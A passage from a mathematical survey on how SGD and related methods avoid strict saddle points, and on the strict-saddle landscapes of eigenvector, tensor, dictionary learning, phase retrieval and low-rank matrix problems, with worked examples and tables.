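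Unit excitation also fails if the noise shrinks to zero along the run, because the average in its definition is at most E‖eₜ‖ and so b cannot be positive. This happens when a model can fit every data point, since all the gradients ∇fᵢ then vanish at the solution. Such a solution is usually a global minimum, so there is no need to escape it, but the theorem no longer applies. The problem is more serious at a strict saddle where every ∇fᵢ is zero.

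Neither problem arises for half-space models. If every ∇fᵢ vanished at a stationary point, the inequality above would give λ = 0, so the point would not be a strict saddle. In any direction perpendicular to all the data points, both the noise and the curvature are zero.

In general there is no such protection. Take two losses in two variables,

f₁ = (x² − y²)/2 + x and f₂ = (x² − y²)/2 − x.

The average of the two losses is (x² − y²)/2, which has a strict saddle at the origin with escape direction y. The two gradients differ only in their first component, so the noise is (1, 0) or (−1, 0) at every point. SGD therefore changes y exactly as gradient descent does, and a run that starts on the x-axis never leaves it.

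With step sizes 1/(t + 2), a run that starts on the axis converges to the saddle with probability one. This is because xₜ = (x₀ − Sₜ)/(t + 1), where Sₜ is the sum of the first t noise terms, and this tends to zero by the law of large numbers.

### Fixing the sample path

In this example only the starts with y₀ = 0 lead to the saddle, so a random start is enough to avoid it. In August 2026 Qiu, Ma and colleagues proved that this holds in general. *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness* drops the assumption about noise and relies instead on the random start, with the noise held fixed.

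The obvious approach would be to reuse the centre-stable manifold theorem, but it needs a single map with the saddle as a fixed point. SGD applies a different map at each step, and the saddle is usually not a fixed point of any of them, because the gradient on a single sample need not vanish there. The proof gets around this in four steps:

1. Fix the sample path, meaning the outcome of every random draw. SGD is then a deterministic method that applies a known sequence of maps.
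2. Change variables to remove the sampled Hessians. Let Jₜ be the difference between the sampled Hessian and the true one at the saddle x*, and let Sₜ be the sum of ηₛJₛ over all s ≥ t. In terms of (I − Sₜ)(xₜ − x*), the main linear part of step t is I − ηₜ∇²f(x*), as in gradient descent. What remains of the Hessian errors becomes negligible as t grows.
3. Split the space into the directions of negative curvature and the rest. For each position in the other directions, there is exactly one position in the negative-curvature directions from which the run can stay near the saddle. This is the many-dimensional version of the equation for y₀. These points form a surface of at most d − 1 dimensions, which has measure zero.
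4. Trace the surface back to the start, as for gradient descent. This works if every step size is below 1/ℓ, where ℓ is a Lipschitz constant for all the sampled gradients.

For almost every sample path, the starting points from which SGD converges to a strict saddle have measure zero. So if the starting point is drawn from a distribution with a density, SGD converges to a strict saddle with probability zero. This holds even if the noise is missing in some directions or vanishes at the saddle.

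For SGD on a finite data set, it is enough that each loss is ℓ-smooth with a locally Lipschitz Hessian and that the step sizes stay below 1/ℓ and shrink like 1/tᵖ with ½ < p ≤ 1. The second step of the proof requires p > ½ because the sums Sₜ exist only if the series of ηₜJₜ converges, so a constant step size is not allowed.

This theorem drops unit excitation but, unlike the result of Mertikopoulos and colleagues, does not cover every starting point. Like the theorem for gradient descent, it gives no guarantee for a fixed start. In the two-variable example, a run with a fixed start on the x-axis ends at the saddle.

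The theorem also gives no rate. On the example with step sizes 1/(t + 2), y after t steps is y₀(t + 2)/2, so a run that starts 10⁻⁶ from the axis needs about two million steps to reach y = 1, and one that starts 10⁻¹² away needs about two trillion. The assumptions allow gradient descent without noise, so they don't rule out the chains of saddles that slow it exponentially.

### Random reshuffling

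Most training code shuffles the data, goes through them once, and shuffles again, rather than drawing each data point independently. This is called random reshuffling, and one pass is an epoch. A data point that has already appeared in an epoch cannot come up again, so in the middle of an epoch the gradient is not an unbiased estimate of ∇f given the earlier draws. Most analyses of SGD require an unbiased estimate.

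The proof with fixed sample paths considers a whole epoch at a time. If the iterate stood still during an epoch, the n gradients would add up to n∇f. The only error comes from the iterate's movement, and it is of order ηₜ. The update multiplies this error by the step size, which makes it of order ηₜ², so the errors have a finite sum if the squared step sizes do.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that random reshuffling from a random start almost surely does not converge to a strict saddle if the step sizes ηₜ are at most 1/(4nℓ) and have an infinite sum, and their squares have a finite sum. They know of no earlier result of this kind for reshuffling. Their check of the error terms holds for every sequence of orderings, so the result does not depend on the shuffle being random and also applies if the order never changes. They cite a finite-time bound by Yu and Li, but it is for a version of reshuffling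 with added perturbations.

*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) had described a different effect, in which the bias of reshuffling itself pushes the run off the saddle. The two-variable example shows this effect if we add xy to f₁ and subtract it from f₂. The average is still (x² − y²)/2, and the noise at the origin still has no y-component.

If SGD starts exactly at the saddle and reshuffles the two losses, the first epoch takes y to −η² in either order. If f₁ comes first, its gradient (1, 0) moves the iterate to (−η, 0), and the step on f₂ then takes y to −η². If f₂ comes first, the iterate moves to (η, 0), and the step on f₁ again takes y to −η². Independent draws would pick the same loss twice half the time, which takes y to +η². The average change in y is then zero, and only chance moves the iterate off the x-axis. With η = 0.1, reshuffling takes y past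 −1 after about 17 epochs.

For n losses and one data point per step, the average push over an epoch that starts at the saddle is, to leading order, −(η²/2) Σ ∇²fᵢ∇fᵢ. This is a small step towards points where the individual gradients are shorter. Beneventano therefore requires

(1/n) Σ ⟨v, ∇²fᵢ(x*)∇fᵢ(x*)⟩ ≠ 0,

where v is an eigenvector with negative eigenvalue −γ at the saddle x*. The number of epochs needed to escape is then proportional to 1/γ and depends only logarithmically on the size of the push. A similar condition covers saddles where v is a flat direction of the Hessian along which f still falls, so the effect can help at non-strict saddles as well.

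The condition is hard to check because it involves the gradient and Hessian of each loss fᵢ at a saddle point whose location is unknown. It fails on the original two-variable example, where the sum is zero, and wherever all the gradients ∇fᵢ vanish. But when it holds, unlike the theorem with a random start, it gives an escape time and covers runs that start exactly on the saddle.

Beneventano also concludes that reshuffling escapes faster than methods with added noise, but this compares the time for one escape with bounds on an entire run. A single escape by perturbed gradient descent also takes a number of steps proportional to 1/γ, up to logarithms. The push from reshuffling can also do harm, because it creates new resting points where it cancels the ordinary gradient step.

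### Steps that are too large

Beneventano's argument follows the average trajectory over all shuffles, which can differ from what happens in nearly every run. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in one variable w. The loss is zw²/2, where z is 1 or a − 1 with equal probability and a is negative. The average loss is aw²/4, so w = 0 is a maximum, which counts as a strict saddle here.

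Each step of SGD multiplies w by 1 − ηz. For a = −1 and η = 0.8, this factor is 0.2 or 2.6 with equal probability. The mean factor is 1.4, so the average of w over all runs grows by 40 per cent per step. But a typical run has about equal numbers of the two factors, and each pair of them multiplies w by 0.2 × 2.6 = 0.52. After 100 steps, w in a typical run has shrunk by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. The average grows only because w becomes extremely large in a few runs.

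In general ln|w| is a sum of independent terms, so SGD converges to the maximum if the average of ln|1 − ηz| is negative. For a = −1 this holds for every η between 0.5 and about 1.28. Gradient descent on the average loss moves away from the maximum at any of these step sizes.

In 2,000 simulated runs with η = 0.8, Ziyin and colleagues saw w concentrate at the maximum. The same happened after they added w⁴/4 to the loss, which creates two minima at ±0.71. No run ended at either minimum, although many had started close to one. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, also went to the maximum in a similar test.

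The example violates two assumptions of Ge and colleagues. The noise is proportional to w, so it is unbounded, and no added vector keeps it from vanishing at w = 0. Unit excitation and the correlated negative curvature condition also fail, because the noise vanishes there.

The theorem of Qiu and colleagues allows vanishing noise, so some other assumption must exclude the example. For a = −0.1 the sampled curvatures are 1 and −1.1, and any step size below 0.9 meets the requirement that η be less than 1/ℓ. With η = 0.2 the two factors are 0.8 and 1.22, whose product is 0.976, and SGD still converges to the maximum from every start. The only remaining assumption that the example can violate is that the step sizes shrink. For small η, the average of ln|1 − ηz| is roughly η|a|/2 minus η² times half the average of z². The gain from the downward curvature is proportional to η and the loss from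 the noise to η², so the gain exceeds the loss once η is small enough, which for a = −0.1 means below 1/11.

With a smaller constant step size, SGD avoids the trap but can still escape slowly. For a = −0.1, no step size up to 1 makes a typical run grow by more than about 0.11 per cent per step, so growing a million-fold takes at least 12,000 steps.

Ziyin and colleagues also tried a two-weight neural network with output w₂(w₁x)², a single input x = 1 and a label that is −1 or 2 with equal probability. With a step size of 0.001, SGD reached the global minima, where the loss is 2.25. With a step size of 0.1, all 1,000 runs went to w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the loss is 2.5. The gradient there is zero for both labels, although the network fits neither.

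However, the origin is not a strict saddle. Writing u for w₂w₁², the average loss is u² − u + 2.5, and since u is cubic in the weights, the Hessian at the origin is zero. SGD therefore stops at a non-strict saddle in this network, which none of the theorems rule out. Ziyin and colleagues note that large networks often still have negative Hessian eigenvalues at the end of training. SGD may have settled at a saddle in these cases, or it may still be leaving one.

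## Eigenvectors, tensors, dictionaries and phase retrieval

The guarantees for SGD and related methods assume the strict-saddle property, or part of it, so applying them to a particular function requires proving that assumption. The first proofs dealt with problems whose solutions are isolated points, or become isolated once equivalent solutions are treated as one.

### The eigenvector problem

Let A be a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. The problem is to minimise f(x) = xᵀAx over all vectors of length 1. The formulas for the sphere give

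χ(x) = 2(Ax − (xᵀAx)x) and M(x) = 2A − 2(xᵀAx)I.

The tangent gradient χ is zero exactly when Ax is a multiple of x, so the stationary points are the unit eigenvectors. For A = diag(3, 2, 1) they are ±e₁, ±e₂ and ±e₃, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The other two axes span the tangent space at eᵢ, and the curvature along eⱼ is 2(λⱼ − λᵢ).

| Point | Value of f | Curvature along e₁ | Curvature along e₂ | Curvature along e₃ | Type |
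|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±e₁ | 3 | – | −2 | −4 | Global maximum |
| ±e₂ | 2 | 2 | – | −2 | Saddle |
| ±e₃ | 1 | 4 | 2 | – | Global minimum |

Only ±e₃ are minima, and every other stationary point is a strict saddle.

The constants depend on the gap g = λ_{d−1} − λ_d between the two smallest eigenvalues. On the arc from e_d to e_{d−1}, at angle θ from e_d, the function equals λ_d + g sin²θ. Its slope along the arc is g sin 2θ and its curvature is 2g cos 2θ. Three points on this arc limit the constants:

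- At e_{d−1} the lowest curvature is −2g, so γ can be at most 2g.
- At the minimum e_d the lowest curvature is 2g, so α can be at most 2g.
- At 45° the curvature is zero along the arc and positive in the other directions, so only the gradient condition can hold. The gradient norm there is g, so τ can be at most g.

For eigenvalues 3, 1.001 and 1, these limits are 0.002, 0.002 and 0.001. If the two smallest eigenvalues are equal, the minima form a circle and the function is not strongly convex around any of them.

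Sun and colleagues give general parameters of this form. In the letters used here, γ and α are c·g, τ is c·g/λ₁ and δ is 2c·g/λ₁, for an absolute constant c > 0. Their τ needs a small correction, because multiplying A by a constant changes the gradient but not g/λ₁. By the limit at 45°, the stated value can hold only if λ₁ is at least c.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction in which data vary most. If A is the average of zzᵀ over the data points z, this direction is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue, which minimises −½wᵀAw over unit vectors w. G is now the gap between the two largest eigenvalues.

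Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz prove that, for data points of length at most 1, this objective is strict saddle with τ, γ and α all of order G. Write w in terms of the eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d of A. The squared coordinates of w sum to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. The average eigenvalue under these probabilities is wᵀAw, and the gradient norm is the standard deviation. If the gradient norm is at most τ, most of the probability must therefore lie on eigenvalues close to the average. With τ below G/32, there are two cases:

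1. The average is within 16τ of λ₁. All the other eigenvalues are at least G lower, so more than half of the probability is on u₁. The point w is then in the well-behaved region around u₁ or −u₁.
2. The average is more than 16τ below λ₁. By Chebyshev's inequality, u₁ has probability at most 1/256. Turning w towards u₁ then has a curvature of about −16τ or lower.

The proof requires a gap in the sample matrix, but the natural assumption is a gap in the population matrix. A sample of order log(d/p)/G² points preserves half of the gap with probability 1 − p. The general bound on generalisation error then gives a sample size of about 1/G² + 1/(εG) for accuracy ε, up to logarithms, compared with 1/ε² without a gap. For G = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, that is about 10,000 points instead of a million.

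An unconstrained version minimises ¼‖A − xxᵀ‖², the squared error of approximating A by a rank-one matrix. Ma shows that its non-zero stationary points are eigenvectors scaled so that ‖x‖² equals the eigenvalue. At such a point with eigenvalue λ < λ₁, the curvature along u₁ is λ − λ₁ < 0. For A = diag(3, 2, 1), the only minima are ±√3·e₁.

### One component of a tensor

A fourth-order tensor is a four-way array of numbers. It has an orthogonal decomposition if there are perpendicular unit vectors a₁, …, a_d, called its components, such that the entry in position (j, k, l, m) is the sum over i of the product of entries j, k, l and m of aᵢ. The problem is to find the components from the array. For vectors u and v, write

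T(u, u, v, v) = Σ (aᵢᵀu)²(aᵢᵀv)².

Ge and colleagues find one component by maximising T(u, u, u, u) over unit vectors u. In coordinates xᵢ = aᵢᵀu, this means minimising −Σxᵢ⁴ on the sphere. The tangent gradient is zero exactly when all the non-zero coordinates have the same size. A stationary point with s non-zero coordinates therefore has non-zero entries ±1/√s and is an equal mixture of s components. For d = 10 there are 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 stationary points.

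If s ≥ 2, the curvature is −8/s in any direction that shifts weight among the components in the mixture. If s = 1, the curvature is 4 in every tangent direction. The 2d points ±aᵢ are therefore the only minima, and the objective has the same value at all of them.

The weakest negative curvature, −8/d, is at an equal mixture of all the components. Ge and colleagues obtain γ = 7/d and α = 3, with τ and δ of order 1/poly(d). Their proof calls a coordinate large if its size exceeds ε₀ = (10d)⁻⁴. A point with a small gradient and at least two large coordinates is close to an equal mixture, so it has negative curvature. If a point with a small gradient has only one large coordinate, it is close to a component. For d = 10, the proof's constants are τ = 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁷.

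### All components at once

After finding one component, we can subtract it and repeat. Ge and colleagues note that methods that search for all components together are often more robust to noise. The obvious objective for a joint search is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between T and the tensor built from the candidates u₁, …, u_d. They could not tell whether it is strict saddle, so they designed another:

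minimise Σ T(uᵢ, uᵢ, uⱼ, uⱼ) over unit vectors u₁, …, u_d,

where the sum runs over all pairs i ≠ j. Each term measures how much two candidates overlap. It is never negative, and it is zero only if no component has a non-zero weight in both. If the total is zero, the d candidates share out d components without overlap, and since each candidate needs at least one, each gets exactly one. The global minima are therefore the true components in any order and with any signs. There are 2ᵈ·d! of them, or about 3.7 billion for d = 10.

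In two dimensions we can find every stationary point. Let u₁ and u₂ be at angles a and b from the first component. The objective then equals

1 + cos 2a · cos 2b.

It has eight minima of value 0, where the candidates lie on different components, and eight maxima of value 2, where they lie on the same one. The other 16 stationary points have value 1, with both candidates halfway between the components. The curvature there is zero if only one candidate turns, but the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and −4 in directions that turn both, so all 16 are strict saddles.

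The general proof uses the same two descent directions. When two candidates share a large coordinate and each has at least two large ones, turning both at once lowers the objective. If one of them has no other large coordinate, some component has too little weight, and turning the other candidate towards that component also lowers the objective. If no two candidates share a large coordinate, they are close to a minimum.

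The result is α = 1, with γ, τ and δ of order 1/poly(d). The polynomials are so large that for d = 10 the proof's values are γ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹, τ = 2 × 10⁻⁷² and δ = 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Ge and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants, and with values this small the theorem gives no useful estimate of practical running times.

### Independent component analysis and the 2015 experiment

Independent component analysis (ICA) separates mixed signals into independent sources. In the simplest case, each source is 1 or −1 with equal probability, x is the vector of d sources, and we observe y = Ax for an unknown matrix A with perpendicular unit columns. The columns are the components of a tensor, and each observation gives an unbiased estimate of its values:

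T(u, u, v, v) = ½ E[‖u‖²‖v‖² + 2(uᵀv)² − (uᵀy)²(vᵀy)²].

The right-hand side would be zero if y were Gaussian with the same covariance, so the method requires non-Gaussian sources. SGD can use this formula without building the tensor, which has d⁴ entries. A stochastic gradient takes about d³ operations for one observation and d³ + d²k for an average over k observations.

Ge and colleagues tested both joint objectives on a random tensor with d = 10, using SGD with added noise and a projection back to the constraints. They chose the step size separately for each objective. The overlap objective always converged within 10,000 iterations. The reconstruction error sometimes failed to, and often made little progress for long periods. Ge and colleagues thought the likely cause was saddles where the Hessian has no significant negative eigenvalue, but they did not compute the Hessians. In the ICA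 problem, with 100 observations per step, the error levelled off at a small value under a constant step size and went to zero under a decreasing one, as the theory predicts.

### Dictionary learning

Dictionary learning is the problem of factorising a d × p matrix Y, whose columns are p observed signals, as Y = A₀X₀, where X₀ has few non-zero entries. The matrix A₀ is the dictionary, and its columns are the basic signals. In the complete case, A₀ is square and invertible.

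Every row of X₀ is then a combination of rows of Y, so some vector q makes qᵀY a row of X₀. Other choices of q mix several rows, and the result has more non-zero entries. The problem therefore becomes a search for the q that makes qᵀY sparsest. A preliminary step, multiplying Y by (YYᵀ)^(−1/2), makes the dictionary nearly orthogonal, and q can then range over the unit sphere. In place of a count of non-zero entries, which is not continuous, Sun and colleagues minimise

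f(q) = (1/p) Σ h(qᵀȳₖ), with h(z) = μ log cosh(z/μ),

where ȳₖ is the k-th column of the processed matrix. The function h is a smooth version of |z|, rounded off within a distance of about μ from zero.

Zhang, Qu and Wright (2020), in *From Symmetry to Geometry*, simplify the problem so that we can calculate the stationary points and their curvature. Each signal is a single dictionary column, and the dictionary is the identity matrix. The function h is the Huber function, which up to a scale factor is z²/(2μ) for |z| ≤ μ and |z| − μ/2 beyond. The objective is then Σh(qᵢ). For μ < 1/√d, the stationary points are the same equal mixtures as in the tensor problem. At a mixture of s columns, the curvature is −√s in directions that shift weight among those columns and 1/μ − √s in directions that add a new column. Only the single columns and their negatives, with s = 1, are minima.

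In Sun and colleagues' theorem for general sparse X₀, the parameters depend on μ in the same way. For large enough p, they are γ = cθ, τ = cθ, α = cθ/μ and δ = √2μ/7, where θ controls how many entries of X₀ are non-zero. Reducing μ makes the bowls steeper and narrower but doesn't change the negative curvature.

The proof first shows that the average of f over all possible data has these properties, and then that, for large p, the gradient and Hessian of f are close to those of the average everywhere on the sphere. With finite p the minima are very close in value but not exactly equal, so f need not strictly have a benign landscape. Any minimum is still good enough, because it gives a close approximation to a row of X₀.

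Practical dictionaries are often overcomplete, with more columns than the signals have entries. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that the geometry is benign for up to three times as many columns as entries, under technical conditions and with an objective based on fourth powers. How far this result extends is an open question.

### Phase retrieval

Detectors in X-ray imaging record the intensity of light but not its phase. Phase retrieval therefore starts from measurements yₖ = |aₖᵀx| of an unknown signal x, where the vectors a₁, …, a_m are known. The standard smooth objective is

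f(z) = (1/4m) Σ (yₖ² − |aₖᵀz|²)².

If x is real, x and −x give identical measurements. If x is complex, multiplying it by any number of absolute value 1 leaves the measurements unchanged, so the solutions form a circle.

Suppose that x is real with length 1 and that the entries of the aₖ are independent standard Gaussians. As m grows, f approaches its average,

¼(3‖z‖⁴ − 2‖z‖² − 4(xᵀz)² + 3),

whose Hessian is (3‖z‖² − 1)I + 6zzᵀ − 2xxᵀ. The stationary points are:

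- z = ±x, with value 0 and curvatures between 2 and 6. These are the global minima.
- z = 0, with value ¾. This is a local maximum, with curvature −3 along x and −1 in perpendicular directions.
- Every z perpendicular to x with ‖z‖² = ⅓, with value ⅔. The curvature along x is −2, so all of them are strict saddles.

It is hard to show that f is close to its average for a realistic number of measurements, because terms such as (aₖᵀz)⁴ are heavy-tailed. If z points along one of the aₖ, that term is about d²‖z‖⁴, which dominates the average unless m is at least of order d². Zhang and colleagues note that a straightforward comparison with the average therefore needs about d² measurements, far more than the d unknowns.

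Sun and colleagues reduced this to order d log³ d by treating the heavy tails more carefully. With ‖x‖ = 1, and treating equivalent solutions as one, their parameters are γ = α = c and τ = δ = c/(d log m). They conjectured from numerical experiments that d log d, or even d, would be enough.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly optimal bounds for the global geometric landscape of phase retrieval*, proved the d log d part for real signals. Write z = rẑ with ‖ẑ‖ = 1, let σ = xᵀẑ, and define three averages over the measurements:

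P = avg (aₖᵀẑ)⁴, Q = avg (aₖᵀẑ)²(aₖᵀx)², S = avg (aₖᵀx)⁴.

At a stationary point other than 0, the slope along z is zero, so r²P = Q. The curvature along x is 3r²Q − S, which equals 3Q²/P − S. With infinitely many measurements, P = S = 3 and Q = 1 + 2σ², so the curvature is (1 + 2σ²)² − 3. This is negative when σ² < (√3 − 1)/2, or |σ| < 0.605. For finite m, P can be far above 3 in some directions, but this does not raise the curvature, because P is in the denominator and Q grows too slowly to offset it. The proof needs only a lower bound on P, which holds with a number of measurements proportional to d.

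In the first of the two remaining regions, where |σ| ≥ 0.5 and z is not close to ±x, Cai and colleagues show that the gradient is never zero, again with order d measurements. In the second, close to ±x, they show that the objective is strongly convex, and only this step needs order d log d measurements.

When m is below d ln m, f is not strongly convex in a ball of fixed radius around x, because a single measurement can make the curvature negative. Among m measurements, the largest (aₖᵀx)² is about 2 ln m. Moving from x along that aₖ until aₖᵀz = 0 takes a distance of only about √(2 ln m / d). At that point, this measurement adds about −2d ln m / m to the curvature in the direction of aₖ, and all the others together add about 2, so the total is negative. This negative curvature does not by itself create a spurious minimum.

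The best proved bound for this objective is still d log d. *Phase retrieval via overparametrized nonconvex optimization* (2025) reports that the standard analysis fails below it, but cites numerical evidence and heuristic arguments that the landscape is benign whenever m is at least a constant multiple of d. *The global landscape of phase retrieval II* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) removes the logarithm by changing the objective. It divides the measurement errors by suitable quantities and proves that three such objectives have benign landscapes with order d Gaussian measurements.

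*The Numerics of Phase Retrieval* (2020) describes a proof that analyses randomly started gradient descent directly, without a landscape theorem. The proof requires order d log¹³ d measurements, but the paper attributes the exponent to the proof technique because far fewer measurements are enough in simulations.

| Result | Measurements, up to a constant | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison with the average | d² | 1,000,000 |
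| Sun and colleagues | d log³ d | 330,000 |
| Cai and colleagues, 2022 | d log d | 6,900 |
| Modified objectives | d | 1,000 |
| Gradient descent from a random start | d log¹³ d | 8 × 10¹³ |

All these results are for random measurement vectors. Imaging in practice usually measures the magnitude of a signal's Fourier transform, and the landscape for those measurements is much less well understood. Objectives that compare absolute values instead of squares have kinks, which the strict-saddle conditions do not allow.

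### Phase synchronisation

Phase synchronisation is the problem of estimating a vector z of d complex numbers, each of absolute value 1, from noisy pairwise products C = zz* + Δ. Here z* is the conjugate transpose of z and Δ is the noise. The standard approach is to minimise −x*Cx over vectors x whose entries all have absolute value 1.

Sun and colleagues report a 2016 theorem by Boumal that, if the noise is small enough, every stationary point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue is a global minimum, so every other stationary point is a strict saddle. The theorem gives no values for γ, τ or δ, and it does not show that the function is strongly convex around the minima, even after treating equivalent solutions as one. A similar result holds when the unknowns are 1 or −1 and the method replaces each of them with a unit vector in the plane. In both cases, theorems about avoiding saddles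 from a random start apply, but running-time bounds that need γ, τ and δ do not.

### Symmetry as the common cause

Each of these problems has a symmetry, such as flipping a sign, swapping two components or rotating a phase, that turns one solution into another without changing the objective. Zhang and colleagues argue that, because of this symmetry, the local minima are the symmetric copies of the true solution and the other stationary points lie at balanced mixtures of those copies. Moving from a balanced mixture towards any one copy lowers the objective.

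The saddles calculated above fit this description. In the eigenvector problem, e₂ is equally far from e₃ and −e₃, and the objective curves down towards both. In phase retrieval, the saddles are equally far from x and −x. In the tensor and dictionary problems, the saddles are equal mixtures of two or more components.

Symmetry explains why there are stationary points between the solutions. If f(y) = f(−y), the slope at 0 is zero, but symmetry does not determine the curvature there. The function (y² − 1)²(y² + 0.1) has the same symmetry and the same two global minima, ±1, as (y² − 1)², but it also has a spurious minimum at 0, where its second derivative is 1.6. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that not every symmetric problem is benign. Their two principles summarise what people have proved case by case and are not a theorem.

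There are also natural counterexamples. Clustering has a permutation symmetry, because the order of the clusters is arbitrary. With two balanced, identical clusters the landscape is benign, but with more than two, spurious minima provably exist. One form of blind deconvolution recovers a short signal and the sparse pattern in which it repeats. Its spurious minima lie near shifted and cut-off copies of the signal, and an algorithm can find one of these minima first and then refine it into the exact answer. In Fourier phase retrieval, shifting or reversing the signal also leaves the data unchanged, and the landscape is so complicated that many basic questions about it are open.

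Symmetry may also explain why plain gradient descent is fast on many of these problems. In the chain of saddles that Du and colleagues built, the coordinate needed to leave a later saddle shrinks at every earlier one, whereas in these problems it grows. For A = diag(3, 2, 1), the curvature at e₁ is −2 along e₂ and −4 along e₃, so a run leaving e₁ moves away from the set of points that lead to the saddle e₂. On the averaged phase retrieval objective, a step of size 0.1 near the maximum at 0 multiplies the component along x by 1.3 and the others by 1.1. In a thousand dimensions, a random starting direction has only about a thirtieth of its length along x, but if the start is close enough to 0, the component along x catches up with the rest in about 21 steps.

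Zhang and colleagues describe this pattern for phase retrieval, dictionary learning and some forms of deconvolution, and cite proofs that gradient descent from a random start is efficient on these problems. The proofs use the arrangement of the saddles as well as the curvature at each one.

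## Low-rank matrix problems, where the minima are not isolated

A table of film ratings has low rank if a few tastes explain all the ratings. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are enough to build all the others as weighted sums. The usual way to recover a low-rank matrix from partial data is to write it as a product of two thin factors and run gradient descent on the factors. Infinitely many pairs of factors give the same product, so the minima form curves and surfaces instead of isolated points.

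### The rank-one case in full

Let M be a symmetric d × d matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d ≥ 0 and perpendicular unit eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d. To approximate M by a matrix of the form xxᵀ, we minimise

f(x) = ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖²,

where ‖·‖² of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The derivatives are

∇f(x) = ‖x‖²x − Mx and ∇²f(x) = ‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ − M.

This is the unconstrained version of principal component analysis, so if the eigenvalues are distinct, the stationary points are 0 and ±√λᵢvᵢ. At each of them the Hessian has the eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d:

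- At 0, the curvature along vⱼ is −λⱼ.
- At ±√λᵢvᵢ, the curvature is 2λᵢ along vᵢ and λᵢ − λⱼ along every other vⱼ.

For M = diag(3, 2, 1) this gives the following values.

| Point | Value of f | Along v₁ | Along v₂ | Along v₃ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | Local maximum |
| ±v₃ | 3.25 | −2 | −1 | 2 | Saddle |
| ±√2·v₂ | 2.5 | −1 | 4 | 1 | Saddle |
| ±√3·v₁ | 1.25 | 6 | 1 | 2 | Global minimum |

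Every point above the last row is a strict saddle because it has negative curvature along v₁. The two minima are isolated if λ₁ > λ₂. If λ₁ = λ₂, the minima form a circle, along which the curvature is zero.

### Rank r and the rotations

For rank r, a d × r matrix U replaces the vector x, and the function is f(U) = ¼‖UUᵀ − M‖², with gradient (UUᵀ − M)U. Let R be an orthogonal r × r matrix (a rotation or a reflection). Then (UR)(UR)ᵀ = UUᵀ, so f(UR) = f(U).

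This freedom makes it easy to find the stationary points. For any U, some R makes the columns of UR perpendicular to one another. The zero-gradient condition then splits into one condition per column, and each non-zero column must be an eigenvector of M whose squared length is its eigenvalue. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues call the stationary points "underfactorizations" of M. Each is formed by taking a subset of these scaled eigenvectors as columns, setting the remaining columns to zero, and applying a rotation.

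Suppose M has rank exactly r. If a stationary point omits an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ > 0, at least one column of U is zero after the rotation, and f has curvature −λ when that column moves along v. So every stationary point with UUᵀ ≠ M is a strict saddle, with curvature −λ_r or lower in some direction. If M has rank two with eigenvalues ¾ and ½, there are four families of stationary points. The value of f is 0.203 if U includes neither eigenvector, 0.141 if it includes only v₂, 0.0625 if it includes only v₁, and 0 if it includes both.

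The minima are the matrices U*R, where U* is one solution and R is any orthogonal matrix. They form a continuous family with r(r − 1)/2 independent directions (none for r = 1, 45 for r = 10), and the Hessian is zero along all of them. So for r ≥ 2, f is not strongly convex near a solution, and the third strict-saddle condition fails as written.

The smallest example has M = 1 and U = (u₁, u₂), with one more column than necessary. Then f = ¼(u₁² + u₂² − 1)², and the minima form the unit circle. At each minimum, the curvature is 0 along the circle and 2 across it.

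A rectangular matrix M = UVᵀ allows more freedom, because multiplying U by any invertible matrix Γ and V by the transposed inverse of Γ leaves the product unchanged. If U and V are single numbers u and v, and M = 1, the minima of ½(uv − 1)² are the points (s, 1/s). The curvature across this curve is s² + 1/s², which is about 100 at s = 10 and has no upper limit. The usual remedy is to add the penalty ⅛‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖², which keeps the two factors about equally large. In the example, only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) remain as minima, and the curvature at both is 2 in every direction. In general, rotations are the only freedom that remains. Products of three or more factors, as in deep linear neural networks, can also have non-strict saddles.

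### Three ways to repair the third condition

One repair is to measure the distance to the whole set of solutions,

dist(U, U*) = min ‖U − U*R‖ over all orthogonal R.

The best R takes little computation. If U*ᵀU has the singular value decomposition AΣBᵀ, then R = ABᵀ.

This distance replaces the distance to a single minimum, but gradient descent also needs a substitute for strong convexity. The regularity condition from the analysis of perturbed gradient descent provides one. It requires the negative gradient to point strongly enough towards the nearest solution, with constants α and β. O'Neill and Wright include both changes in their "robust strict saddle" property. Its third condition is that the point lies within δ of a minimum and the regularity condition holds out to 2δ.

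Their proof shows why rotations do not prevent convergence. Each gradient step reduces the distance to the solution that was nearest before the step. If a different solution is nearest afterwards, it is even closer, so the distance to the nearest solution still shrinks. In the circle example, the condition holds with α = 1.9 and β = 3 at every point within 0.3 of the circle, so each step of size ⅓ multiplies the squared distance to the circle by at most 0.37.

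Jin and colleagues computed the constants for ½‖UUᵀ − M‖² when M has rank r. The gradient threshold τ is λ_r^(3/2)/24, the negative curvature γ is λ_r/3, and the radius δ is √λ_r/3. Within distance δ of the set of minima, the regularity condition holds with α = 2λ_r/3 and β = 10λ₁. The powers differ because U scales like the square root of M, so distances scale with √λ_r, curvatures with λ_r and gradients with λ_r^(3/2).

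The function is a polynomial of degree four, so it has no global Lipschitz constants, but perturbed gradient descent stays in a bounded region. With κ = λ₁/λ_r, a run that starts exactly at the stationary point U = 0 gets within ε of a solution in about

rκ⁴ log⁴(dκ/p) + κ log(λ_r/ε)

steps, up to a constant, with probability at least 1 − p. For r = 5 and κ = 10, the factor rκ⁴ is 50,000. Jin and colleagues suspect that the fourth power comes from their use of one Hessian Lipschitz constant for the whole region, and that a finer analysis could reduce it.

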